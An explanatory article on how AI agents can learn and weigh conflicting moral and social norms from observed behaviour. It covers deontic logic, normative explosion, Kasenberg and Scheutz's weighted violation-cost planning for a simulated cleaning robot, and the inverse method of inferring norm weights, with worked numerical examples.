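# Learning moral norms and values from how people act when norms conflict

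## Norms, conflicts and the idea of learning values by watching

Learning norms from behaviour is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which a program observes people or other programs and works out from their actions which rules they follow and how much each rule matters to them. Its purpose is to build robots and software agents that respect the moral and social rules of the people around them. These rules often conflict, which makes it harder for an agent to decide what to do. But conflicts also give an observer information, because a person who cannot follow two rules at once has to break one, and the observer can see which one they break.

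Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend at a café at noon. On her way, she comes upon a stranger who has fallen and cannot get up alone. She stops to help, which makes her late. This suggests that helping mattered more to her on this occasion than being on time, but she may have forgotten the promise, or she may know that her friend is always late. One choice also doesn't establish a general ranking. If the stranger had only dropped a glove and the friend had been waiting for a lift to hospital, the same woman might have walked on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* likewise says that whether keeping a promise or preventing harm takes priority depends on how important the promise is and how bad the harm is.

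Even an observer who knew that she had both duties in mind could not tell why she chose as she did. The philosopher Ross (1930) discussed almost this case in *The Right and the Good*. He would break a trivial promise to help the victims of an accident, and he considered two explanations. The first is that helping produces more good. The second, which he defended, is that he has a duty to keep promises and a duty to relieve distress, and in the circumstances the duty to relieve distress is "more of a duty". Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that each would settle the matter if no other moral consideration applied. Both explanations predict that he stops to help. They predict different choices when keeping the promise and helping would do equal amounts of good. Ross would then keep the promise, while someone who counts only the good produced would have no reason to prefer either.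 An observer could in principle tell the two explanations apart, but only by observing people in such near-ties and knowing how much good they expected from each option, which recordings of behaviour seldom show.

### Norms, obligations and permissions

A norm is a rule about what people must, may or must not do. It may be moral ("do not injure") or social ("do not interrupt"). *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019), which analyses what a robot would need to handle human norms, defines a norm more exactly as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a certain context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that one another follow it. This demand separates norms from shared tastes. Queueing for coffee is a norm because people insist that others do it, while putting milk in coffee is only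 a common taste. Values, such as fairness or freedom, are broader than norms. They bear on many kinds of action in many contexts and do not prescribe a particular act in a particular place.

In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, O A means that A is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) defines the other terms using O: A is forbidden when not-A is obligatory (O ¬A), and permitted when not-A is not obligatory (¬O ¬A). For example, the woman on her way to the café may take the longer route if nothing obliges her to avoid it.

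### Norm conflicts and normative explosion

A norm conflict is a situation in which several norms bind an agent who cannot keep them all. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, adopt a formal definition from the logician Lou Goble's *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009). Two things A and B conflict when

O A ∧ O B ∧ ¬◇(A ∧ B)

that is, when A is obligatory, B is obligatory, and A and B are not possible together. In a later handbook chapter, Goble adds that each of the things must be possible by itself, and that a conflict can involve any number of obligations, all of them feasible singly but not jointly.

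Some conflicts between norms are easy to resolve. If one obligation clearly has priority, the agent knows what to do, although the other obligation still applies and she fails to meet it. Philosophers usually reserve the term "moral dilemma" for conflicts in which neither side overrides the other. In the hardest of these, both sides come from the same norm, as in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Easy conflicts are the useful ones for someone trying to learn priorities. A choice between two applications of the same norm reveals nothing about how that norm ranks against others.

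Conflicts are everyday events, but in the standard system of deontic logic, one conflict implies that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this result normative explosion. The derivation for the café case is as follows, where A stands for "she is at the café at noon".

1. She promised, so O A.
2. She also ought to help the stranger, and helping makes it impossible to be at the café at noon. If an obligation extends to whatever its fulfilment necessitates, she ought not to be at the café at noon: O ¬A.
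3. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both (the principle of aggregation). So O(A ∧ ¬A).
4. A contradiction entails every statement, and whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory (the principle of inheritance). So O B, for any B at all. She ought to rob the café.

Steps 3 and 4 are the derivation that *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance* (Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus, 2012) gives for two contradictory obligations. Step 2 connects this derivation to everyday conflicts, where the obligations rarely contradict each other logically but circumstances make it impossible to meet them all. Such a conflict leads to explosion only with a further premise, either the one in step 2 or the principle that "ought" implies "can", although Kasenberg and Scheutz write as if any conflict led to explosion immediately.

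Standard deontic logic also has an axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Deleting it does not stop the explosion, because the derivation never uses it. Logicians have therefore given up or weakened aggregation, inheritance, or the rule that a contradiction entails everything. Each of these changes stops the explosion but also blocks some reasonable inferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who has made two incompatible promises about meeting Jones and who also ought to visit Tom and, if he visits Tom, to hand him a letter. The letter has nothing to do with Jones, yet under any of the three changes it no longer follows that he ought to hand it over. Newer "adaptive" logics, such as the ones Strasser and colleagues propose, suspend these principles only for obligations that actually conflict.

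A logic that can handle conflicting norms does not by itself determine what the agent should do. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore add a ranking that permits the agent to leave the weaker of two conflicting obligations unfulfilled. Where the ranking leaves ties, they give each norm a numerical weight relative to the others and have the agent keep its violations as low in weight and as short as it can. Another tradition treats norms as defeasible, which means they hold unless a recognised exception overrides them. "Keep your appointments" then never conflicts with "help the injured", because an emergency is an exception to keeping appointments.

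### The walk to the café as a model

To learn from behaviour, a program needs a description of the situation where the behaviour takes place. Most of the research describes it with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. An MDP consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

The café case makes a small one. Let each step last five minutes. A state records the time, where the woman is, and whether the stranger is still down. She has two actions, "walk" and "help". Walking takes her to the café in one step. Helping gets the stranger up with probability 0.8; otherwise the stranger is still on the ground five minutes later. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions, for example:

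(11:55, street, stranger down), help, (12:00, street, stranger up), walk, (12:05, café, stranger up)

The demonstrator is the person or program whose trajectories the learner studies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "when a stranger is down, help with probability 0.9". A reward function assigns each state or action a number that measures how good it is for the agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program has a reward function and searches for a policy that yields as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

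That inference requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's values or norms produce behaviour. The simplest assumption is that people always take the best action. It is also brittle, because a single lapse refutes it. Researchers therefore often assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes happen:

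P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here P(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking that action, and the sum runs over all actions a′ available in the state. β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. If helping is worth 3 to the woman and walking on is worth 2, then with β = 0 she chooses at random and helps half the time. With β = 1 she helps in about 73 per cent of cases, and with β = 5 in more than 99 per cent.

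An observer can also use the formula in reverse, to infer her values from her behaviour. If she helps in eight of ten such encounters, the odds are four to one, so β times the difference in value between helping and walking on is about 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. A difference of 1.39 with β = 1 fits the record as well as a difference of 0.69 with β = 2. She may value helping a good deal more than walking on and choose somewhat erratically, or value it a little more and choose more consistently. The observer has to assume one number to obtain the other. There is a proof that behaviour alone does not reveal values, so the problem is not specific to this formula.

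A reward function also contains little information about rules. It might include the numbers 3 and 2 but no record of a promise. Some researchers therefore use norm inference, in which the program looks for an explicitly stated norm that explains the behaviour. Researchers often write such norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds four operators to ordinary logic. Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, defines these operators as follows. The examples come from the café case.

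| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p holds at the next time step | X café: one step from now she is at the café |
| G p (always) | p holds now and at every later step | G ¬injured: nobody is ever injured |
| F p (eventually) | p holds now or at some later step | F café: she gets to the café sooner or later |
| p U q (until) | p holds until q holds | street U ¬down: she stays in the street until the stranger is up |

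The promise becomes ¬noon U café, which means she is at the café by noon. The duty to help becomes G(down → (street U ¬down)), which means that whenever a stranger is down, she stays in the street until the stranger is up. The trajectory above satisfies the second formula but breaks the first, and walking on would have done the reverse. No trajectory from the starting state satisfies both.

Kasenberg uses that fact to define a norm conflict, in worlds where chance plays a part, as any situation in which the probability of obeying all one's norms is zero. The definition is precise, but it excludes near-conflicts. If a passing taxi gave the woman one chance in a hundred of obeying both norms, the case would no longer count as a conflict, although she would face much the same choice.

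### Why learn norms, and what an agent needs to learn them

Kasenberg argues that writing such formulas by hand will not suffice, because people have too many norms, and norms vary between cultures and over time. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) point out that each person keeps adding exceptions and changing their mind, so norms that were once consistent come to conflict, and an agent with outdated knowledge of them causes friction. Conflicts also make norms harder to learn, because the learner has to work out the priorities between norms as well as the norms themselves, and the behaviour it sees may be a compromise that does not fully follow any of them.

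According to Kasenberg and Scheutz, an agent that is to use norms as people do needs representations of them that depend on context, that it can state to others, and that it can learn, if possible from a single instruction. Malle and colleagues work out these requirements in detail. They asked people which prescriptions apply in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95 per cent of the norms mentioned belonged to one scene only. An agent must therefore recognise where it is before it can know what is expected of it. They also argue that norms come in degrees. English terms for prohibition range from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and people largely agree on their order. These degrees make conflicts tractable, because breaking a weakly demanded norm is less serious than breaking a strongly demanded one.

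Stating norms matters because people ask for reasons. When the woman arrives late, she tells her friend that someone had fallen, and the friend understands which norm she put ahead of the other. An agent trained by IRL cannot give this kind of explanation. Malle and colleagues object that such agents "cannot express what they have learned" and can say only that some action is best in the context. They also object that an agent without representations of norms cannot recognise that two norms conflict.

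They are also sceptical about how much can be learned by watching. On a hot day at the beach many people eat ice cream and many people queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm, and a record of who did what does not show the difference. The consequences of an action give some evidence. Everybody would rather be served at once, and when people accept a disadvantage such as waiting without obvious benefit to themselves, that suggests a norm. Disapproval is also evidence, as when someone scolds a queue-jumper. But prohibitions are nearly invisible, since a person who obeys one usually does nothing visible, and where people obey well there is little scolding to learn from. An observer also needs to know people's roles. A program that watched a classroom without knowing who the teacher was would infer that the teacher keeps breaking the rules.

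Malle and colleagues concluded that observation alone would not produce a norm-competent agent. They recommended giving the agent a starting set of norms and letting it revise them through instruction, observation, feedback and questions. They were judging the algorithms of 2019, but the problems in the beach and classroom examples come from limited evidence, so even a better algorithm would need more information to solve them.

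Systems that learn norms from behaviour differ greatly in design, but they can be compared by asking three questions. The first is whether the designer assumes that the demonstrator is following norms, maximising a reward or doing something less orderly. The second is how the system settles a conflict between norms, for instance by weights, a fixed ranking or exceptions. The third is what evidence there is that the system has recovered the norms people hold, rather than other rules that might fit the same recordings. This last question is easiest to answer when the demonstrator is a program, because the researchers chose its norms and can compare them with what the system learned. Researchers don't have a known set of norms to check against when the demonstrators are human, so they have to rely on what people say about their reasons and on how well the learned norms predict what they do next.

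## A cleaning robot whose rules cannot all be kept

A household robot that has to clean, stay out of conversations and hurt nobody will sooner or later be unable to do all of these at once. Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their method for such cases on a simulated vacuum cleaner. The designer gives the robot its norms as LTL formulas, along with a norm weight for each. Learning the weights from behaviour is a separate task, which the same researchers took up afterwards. The vacuum cleaner has four norms, which formulas like these can express:

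| Norm | Possible LTL formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the rooms | G clean | 1 |
| Do not talk over people | G ¬(robotTalks ∧ humanTalks) | 5 |
| Avoid damage | G ¬damage | 200 |
| Do not injure humans | G ¬injury | 40,000 |

Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying all of them by the same number changes no decision.

### Why the robot cannot just aim to keep every norm

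Earlier planning methods could find the policy most likely to satisfy a single LTL formula. In *Stochastic Planning with Conflicting Temporal Logic Goals*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) use a smaller version of the cleaning robot to show where such a method fails if all the norms are joined into one formula with "and". The robot's room contains some dirt. Each step of vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses two units of charge, and the robot can recharge at a dock. Its two norms are to vacuum at every step until the room is clean (weight 1) and never to let its battery die (weight 2).

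If the room is dirty enough, the robot cannot keep both norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the conflict begins when there are more units of dirt than of charge, but by their own figures it begins sooner, when the charge is less than twice the dirt. The highest achievable probability of keeping both norms is then zero. Every policy achieves that, including standing still forever, so all policies are equally good and the robot behaves as if it had no norms.

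Maximising the probability of full compliance also works badly when that probability is slightly above zero. Suppose a reckless route gives the robot a one-in-a-million chance of keeping every norm, while a careful route certainly breaks a minor one. The robot takes the reckless route, however much harm it does in the other 999,999 cases.

Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore want an agent to satisfy as many norms as it can when norms conflict, give priority to the more important ones, and break a norm for as short a time as possible.

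### Suspending a norm at a price

Their method allows the robot to ignore a norm at some time steps, at a cost. The violation cost of a trajectory τ for a norm φ is the smallest discounted count of steps that one would have to delete for the rest of the trajectory to satisfy φ:

Viol(φ, τ) = min over J of Σ γᵗ, summed over the steps t in J, where τ without the steps in J satisfies φ

The discount factor γ, which is 0.99 in the simulations, makes each step count slightly less than the one before. The robot multiplies each norm's violation cost by its weight and adds up the results. Talking over someone at steps 0 and 1, for example, adds 5 × (1 + 0.99) = 9.95 to the total. A trajectory that keeps every norm has a total of zero.

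To minimise this cost, the robot must track the status of each norm. A program first translates each formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads an endless sequence of situations and accepts the sequences that satisfy the formula. The automaton for "never let the battery die" has two states, "fine so far" and "broken". When the battery dies, the automaton moves to "broken" and stays there.

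Suspending a norm freezes its automaton for one step. If the robot suspends the battery norm when the battery is dead, the automaton stays in "fine so far", and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight, 2. Each lapse adds a penalty, so the robot has an incentive to return to compliance quickly. Without suspension, one lapse would break an "always" norm permanently, and the robot would have no further incentive to comply with it.

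The method then joins the automata to the MDP. A state of the combined model records the situation in the world and the state of every automaton, and an action consists of a physical movement plus a choice to keep or suspend each norm. This is necessary because the best action can depend on history, for instance on whether the robot has already done something that a norm requires. In the combined model, the current state contains all the history that matters. The lowest expected cost V from a world state s and automaton states q then satisfies

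V(s, q) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over u of [ Σ wᵢuᵢ + γ V(s′, q′) ]

Here the first sum runs over the possible next states s′, and uᵢ is 1 if the robot suspends norm i and 0 if it keeps it. The choice of u is inside the sum because the robot decides which norms to suspend after it sees its next state. An algorithm called value iteration starts from a guess for every V and applies the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing. The robot then takes the actions with the lowest expected cost.

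The robot always minimises expected cost, so it treats near-conflicts the same way as conflicts. The sharp boundary in the definition of a norm conflict therefore does not affect what the robot does.

When a norm requires something to happen repeatedly, the lowest-penalty path may postpone it forever. To avoid this, the 2017 version has the robot occasionally pick a random action from a set that leaves compliance possible. That set can include actions for which the robot has to suspend a norm, so the random action may itself violate one. This is harmless in a simulated room with a battery, but it would not be acceptable in a robot with a norm against injury.

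### What the simulated robots did

The robot with the two norms vacuums until it has to recharge, docks, charges a little and goes back to work. It repeats this until the room is clean. Kasenberg and Scheutz then removed the battery norm, and the robot behaved the same way, because a robot with a dead battery cannot clean. They take this as evidence that the method lets a robot give up a norm briefly to satisfy it later. Because the behavior was the same, someone watching the robot could not tell whether it had a battery norm.

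In a second test, with a clearer conflict, the agent moves on a grid of six cells. It has to spend as much time as possible in a goal cell (weight 1) while staying out of a bad cell on the direct route. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the agent in a random direction. When avoiding the bad cell also has weight 1, the direct route carries a penalty of at least 2, since the agent suspends both norms for one step. The detour keeps it away from the goal for three steps, for a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, so the agent goes through the bad cell. When avoiding the bad cell has weight 5, the direct route's penalty is at least 6 and the agent takes the detour.

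Kasenberg reports that the behaviour in every simulated domain matched the researchers' intuitions about what was right given the norms and weights. This checks that the algorithm works as its designers intended, but doesn't test whether other people would find the robot's compromises acceptable.

The papers report no running times, but the time needed grows exponentially with the number of norms. If each automaton has two states, four norms multiply both the number of world states and the number of available actions by 16. With ten norms, each factor is 1,024, so the program has to evaluate over a million combinations for each original pair of state and action. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest working out which norms are likely to be relevant and ignoring the others. Malle and colleagues found that most norms belong to a single kind of scene, which makes this approach more promising, but the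 robot would have to recognise the scene correctly. The method also assumes that the robot knows the probability of every outcome of every action, which is rarely true outside a simulation.

### Measuring badness in time steps

Counting the steps a violation lasts works fairly well for noise and dirt. Talking over someone for ten seconds is roughly ten times as bad as doing it for one. Counting steps works much less well for serious harm. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) say the "critical assumption" of their measure is that badness depends mainly on duration, and that this probably does not hold for real moral norms. They believe their approach could accommodate other measures.

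How the robot ranks injuries depends on how the designer defines "injury". If the word applies only while the robot is hurting someone, a blow takes one step and incurs a penalty of 40,000, whether it kills or leaves a bruise. Pressing on someone's foot for three steps incurs almost three times that penalty. If the word applies for as long as anyone remains hurt, a wound that heals in ten steps incurs a penalty of about 382,000, and a death incurs 4 million, the maximum for this norm. This ranking is more sensible, but a permanent scar also incurs 4 million.

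Measuring a violation by its duration also leaves out the number of victims. With a single formula against injury, hurting two people in the same time step counts as no worse than hurting one. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, corrected this by counting the objects involved in a violation instead of the time steps. Their example is a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, with enough money for only one. Walking out of the shop takes one step however much the robot has stolen, but counting the unpaid items makes stealing both twice as bad as stealing one.

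The discount can also lead the robot to cause an injury for the sake of clean rooms, if the injury is far enough in the future. Kasenberg and Scheutz need the discount so that endless violations have finite penalties that the robot can compare, but they concede that it is debatable whether violations in the distant future should count for less. With their numbers, rooms that stay dirty forever have a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. An injury that lasts one step and happens 600 steps from now has a penalty of 40,000 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 96. The robot would therefore use a floor polish that kept the rooms clean from now on but was certain to injure someone in a fall 600 steps later, which is ten hours if a step lasts one minute.

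### Weights or a strict order of priority

Weights allow many small violations to outweigh a serious one. Without the discount, 40,001 steps of dirt would be worse than one step of injury, and the robot would hurt someone to prevent them. With the discount, dirt can never outweigh an immediate and certain injury, because the discounted total for endless dirt is only 100. Even if the robot left the rooms dirty, talked over people and damaged things at every step forever, the total would be 100 + 500 + 20,000 = 20,600, about half the weight of one step of injury now.

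The robot does accept a small risk of injury. If the only way to avoid endless dirt carries a probability p of an immediate injury lasting one step, the expected penalty for that option is 40,000p. The robot takes the option when this is less than 100, the penalty for endless dirt, or when p is below 1 in 400. If ten thousand households had such a robot and each robot once took a risk just under that limit, about 25 people would be injured. By the same calculation, the robot accepts a risk of damage of up to one half.

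Under a strict order of priority, the robot would never take such a risk, however dirty the floor. It would first minimise injury and use the other norms only to choose between actions that are equally safe. But almost anything a robot does near people carries some risk. If moving about the house has a one-in-a-billion chance of tripping someone and staying in the dock has none, the strict robot stays in the dock for ever, while the weighted robot would clean. A designer could tell the strict robot to treat tiny risks as zero, but would then have to decide how much risk clean floors are worth, which the weights already specify.

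Researchers have long ranked norms in a strict order of priority, particularly for vehicles. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes a car that should stay in the right-hand lane and avoid obstacles, where avoiding obstacles takes priority. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses "rulebooks", in which one rule may rank above another, rank equally with it, or not be comparable with it. Each rule also has its own measure of violation, so norms don't all have to be measured by duration. For example, a rule about collisions could use impact speed, while a rule about noise could use minutes.

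Recent work on artificial agents with norms also uses strict orders. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral decisions in MDPs, requires every norm in a hierarchy to have a different force. The reinforcement learning agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) puts avoiding violations ahead of its ordinary reward. This priority keeps the agent from violating norms to gain reward, but it does not specify how to trade one norm against another.

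The shopping robot combines both approaches. Kasenberg and colleagues give each rule a weight and a priority level. The robot uses the weights to trade off rules on the same level, but no amount of success on a lower level can justify a violation on a higher one. The rule against stealing is on the higher level, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch. When asked why it did not leave with everything, it can answer that this would have broken a more important rule. The shop example involves no chance, however, so the problem of tiny risks does not arise.

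*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) also deals with uncertainty, minimising weighted violations within a logic of norms and beliefs. In its example, an ambulance is approaching a self-driving car from behind. The car should move right to let it pass (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2), and it is uncertain whether one is. Engesser and Ciabattoni's method compares the worst cases. Moving could incur a violation of weight 2 and staying certainly incurs one of weight 1, so the car stays. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method would use the probability of a cyclist. If that were 10 per cent, moving would have an expected violation weight of 0.2, and the car would move. The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, which are often unavailable, but it would keep the car in place even if a cyclist were extremely unlikely.

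Engesser and Ciabattoni also avoid the conflict by rewriting the norms. The car must move right if it believes an ambulance is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and must not move right if it cannot rule one out. The two norms never apply together, so their relative weight no longer matters, but someone has to think of the exception beforehand.

### Letting the later statement win

In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) describe an agent that works from what a person has said and when they said it, without using weights. In their example, a sister said "Do not help me cook" weeks ago and now says "Help me cook these vegetables".

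The calculus separates what a person has said from what the agent infers that they believe. The agent makes these inferences by inheritance. Obligations pass upwards to more general behaviour, so someone who must wear a helmet must also wear head protection. Prohibitions pass downwards to more specific behaviour, so someone who must not cook must not cook vegetables either. Both also carry over to more specific circumstances, so a duty to wear a helmet on a bicycle still applies at night. These inferences are defeasible, meaning that the agent draws them unless the person has since said something that contradicts them.

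The order of the statements therefore affects the result. If the sister first forbids cooking vegetables and later says "You must help cook vegetables", the second statement creates an exception, so helping is obligatory but cooking peppers alone is still forbidden. If she says them in the opposite order, the prohibition cancels the obligation completely.

Systems with several agents commonly resolve such conflicts by preferring the more recent norm, the norm from the higher authority, or the more specific norm. Olson and colleagues reject the last of these, known in law as *lex specialis*, as a "red herring". They argue that when the specific norm wins regardless of order, there was no conflict. "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" are compatible, since a person can cook something else. Where two norms do conflict, their theorems show that the later one wins. Engesser and Ciabattoni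 instead recommend giving more specific norms higher weights. The two approaches give different results when the sister first says "You must help cook vegetables" and then "You cannot cook vegetables". The obligation to help survives if specific norms have higher weights, but not in the calculus.

The proofs establish what follows from the calculus. Olson and colleagues judge the results by their own sense of what a speaker means and did not test them on people. They also assume that speakers are sincere and unambiguous. Within those limits, the calculus makes norms easy to change, because the agent only has to record one more statement. A robot that uses Kasenberg and Scheutz's method has to rebuild its combined model and recompute its policy instead.

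But the calculus finds conflicts by comparing the meanings of behaviours, so it misses the many conflicts that come from circumstances. If vegetables are the only food in the house, a person who must cook and must not cook vegetables has a conflict, but it can't be found from the wording of the two norms. A robot with a model of the kitchen would find that it could not keep both. The conflict between cleaning and battery life also comes from circumstances, since it depends on how much dirt and charge there is.

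Recency is also a poor guide to importance. Suppose a mother tells her son "Call me if you are ill", and the next day adds "Don't call me at work". A week later he falls ill while she is at work. Both statements are about calling her and both apply, so under the calculus the later one takes precedence and he must not call. Most mothers would want him to call, and an agent that gave illness a much higher weight than an interruption would do so.

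## A grid world where priorities are read off behaviour

The vacuum cleaner's designers set its weights, from 1 for clean rooms to 40,000 for injuries. Few people could put such numbers on their own norms, but people choose between norms whenever they cannot keep both. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore reversed their planning method, which derives behaviour from weights. Their learning program takes a list of norms in LTL and some recorded trajectories, and returns the weights that best explain the recorded behaviour. They call this inverse norm conflict resolution.

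### Bounds from single choices

Suppose a housekeeper has two norms, to keep the floor clean (weight w₁) and to make no noise while someone is on the phone (weight w₂). There are crumbs on the floor, vacuuming them up takes one step, and a phone call will last two more steps. She waits for the call to end. Waiting leaves the floor dirty for two extra steps, while vacuuming at once would have made noise for one. If she minimises her weighted violation cost, then

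2w₁ ≤ w₂

The next day there are crumbs again, but this time the call will last four more steps, and she vacuums straight away. She prefers one step of noise to four extra steps of dirt, so

w₂ ≤ 4w₁

Only the ratio between the weights matters, so they can be set to sum to one. Replacing w₂ with 1 − w₁ turns the first inequality into 3w₁ ≤ 1 and the second into 1 ≤ 5w₁, so w₁, the weight for a clean floor, lies between 0.20 and 0.33. These calculations leave out the discount, which makes little difference over a few steps. A call lasting three steps would narrow the range further. If she waited, w₁ would be at most 0.25, and if she vacuumed, it would be at least 0.25.

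Her behaviour in a quiet house gives no such bound. When nobody is on the phone she vacuums at once, which breaks neither norm, whereas leaving the crumbs for k steps would add a penalty of k × w₁. Her choice implies only that 0 ≤ k × w₁, which is true of every weight the method allows. However many times she is recorded vacuuming a quiet house, w₁ could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. An observer learns about priorities only when the demonstrator does worse on one norm to do better on the other.

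Some conflicts are also much more informative than others. In one scene that Kasenberg and Scheutz used to test their planner, the vacuum cleaner finds a puddle that would damage it. It waits three steps for the puddle to evaporate and incurs a penalty of 2.97 for the dirty floor. An observer could conclude that avoiding a step of damage counts at least three times as much as a step of cleanliness. In another scene, there is broken glass on the floor and a person on the phone in the next room. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot for one step. The robot instead interrupts the call to warn the person and leaves the glass there permanently, with penalties of 100 for the floor and 3.96 for the likely interruption. This choice shows that avoiding damage counts at least a hundred times as much as cleanliness.

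The designers' ratio was 200, but neither scene rules out a ratio of a million. No choice between a dirty floor and certain, immediate damage could rule out the higher ratio, because the total discounted penalty for even endless dirt never exceeds 100. Choices involving a risk of damage could rule it out. If the robot accepted a 40 per cent risk of damage to prevent endless dirt but refused a 60 per cent risk, the ratio would have to lie between about 167 and 250.

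The same geometry appears in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study reward functions that are weighted sums of features, such as the colour of a cell. Each action by an optimal demonstrator rules out the weights under which another action would have been better, and the remaining weights form a region with straight edges. In their example, a grid has six cells, some white and one grey, and the demonstrator walks to an exit while avoiding the grey cell. One recorded walk shows only that grey is no better than white, so the two could still be equally bad. A walk from the top right corner, where avoiding the grey cell requires a detour, narrows the weights as far as the demonstrator's complete policy would. Violation cost is also a weighted sum, so the result carries over to norms.

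Exact bounds stop working when the demonstrator is inconsistent. If the housekeeper waits through a five-step call on the third day, then 5w₁ ≤ w₂, which contradicts w₂ ≤ 4w₁, and no weights fit all three days. She may have misjudged the length of the call, or the call may have been important. A usable method has to find the best-fitting weights even when none fit all the observations.

### How the program finds the weights

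The program first works out the state of each norm's automaton at every moment of the recordings. It can then compare choices the demonstrator made when the world and the automata were in the same combined state.

Next it builds an observed policy. In each combined state that the demonstrator visited, every action the demonstrator took at least once counts as permissible, and the observed policy gives all permissible actions the same probability. It ignores how often each one occurred. If the housekeeper waits through nine two-step calls and vacuums during the tenth, waiting and vacuuming each get a probability of one half. This suits a demonstrator that never errs and picks at random between equally good actions. With a human demonstrator, one lapse would count as much as nine considered choices. States that the demonstrator never visited have no influence on the fit. (The sentence about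 this in the paper excludes the visited states instead, which must be a slip, since it would leave nothing to fit.)

The program compares the observed policy with a prediction based on noisy rationality, in which violation cost takes the place of reward:

P(a | s) = exp(−β · Σ wᵢVᵢ(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β · Σ wᵢVᵢ(s, a′))

Vᵢ(s, a) is the expected violation cost for norm i if the demonstrator takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Kasenberg and Scheutz include the noise so that the prediction changes smoothly with the weights and gives every action some probability, which their measure of mismatch requires. The noise does not model human error, because they assume that the demonstrator acts optimally.

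That measure is relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an observed distribution P and a predicted distribution Q it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The mismatch is zero when the prediction agrees with the demonstrator's behaviour, and grows as the prediction gives less probability to what the demonstrator did. If the housekeeper always waits, the mismatch is 0.11 when the model predicts waiting with probability 0.9, and 2.30 when it predicts waiting with probability 0.1. The program adds up the mismatches along the paths the observed policy would produce from the starting state, discounting later ones, and searches for the weights that minimise the total.

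It searches by projected gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest. In each state, the slope of the mismatch for norm i is

β × (violation of norm i after the observed actions − violation of norm i that the model predicts)

The program moves each weight against its slope, so a norm's weight rises when the demonstrator breaks the norm less than the current weights predict, and falls when the demonstrator breaks it more. After each change, the projection replaces the weights with the nearest set of non-negative numbers that sums to one.

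The two-step phone call shows one round of this, with β = 2 and both weights starting at 0.5. The penalty is 2 × 0.5 = 1 for waiting and 0.5 for vacuuming, so the model gives waiting a probability of 0.27. On average it predicts 0.54 steps of dirt and 0.73 steps of noise. The housekeeper waited, which meant two steps of dirt and no noise. With a step size of 0.05, w₁ drops to 0.354 and w₂ rises to 0.573, and the projection turns these into 0.39 and 0.61. The model now gives waiting a probability of 0.42.

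If the two-step call were the only evidence, the program would keep lowering the weight for a clean floor until it reached zero, because every reduction makes waiting more probable. The four-step call favours a higher weight. With both calls, the search settles at w₁ = 0.30 if β = 2 and at 0.25 if β = 150. Both values lie within the bounds of 0.20 and 0.33. The housekeeper's choices do not favour any value within that range over another, and the result depends on how much noise the researcher assumed.

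The slope formula treats each Vᵢ as fixed while the weights change, although the best policy, and so Vᵢ, depends on the weights. Once the cost estimates have settled, the formula is still exact except at the weights where the best policy switches. This is because a small change in the weights usually leaves the best policy, and so each norm's violation cost, unchanged. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe the formula only as an approximation that works well in practice.

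To save time, the program alternates between one round of updates to the cost estimates and one small change to the weights, without waiting for the estimates to settle. The cost equation printed in the paper contains an error. The discounted future cost is inside the sum over norms, so a program with four norms would add it four times. The future would then count 4 × 0.99 = 3.96 times as much as the present, and the estimates would grow without limit. The term belongs outside the sum, where it is added once. The published results are sensible, so the error is almost certainly in the typesetting and not in the program.

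### Nine cells and four routes

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a three-by-three grid. The demonstrator starts in the bottom left corner. The "good cell" is the top left corner, and the "bad cell" lies between the start and the good cell. One norm requires the demonstrator to be in the good cell at all times (weight w₁), and the other requires it to stay out of the bad cell (weight w₂). A move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions. A demonstrator that moves into a wall stays where it is.

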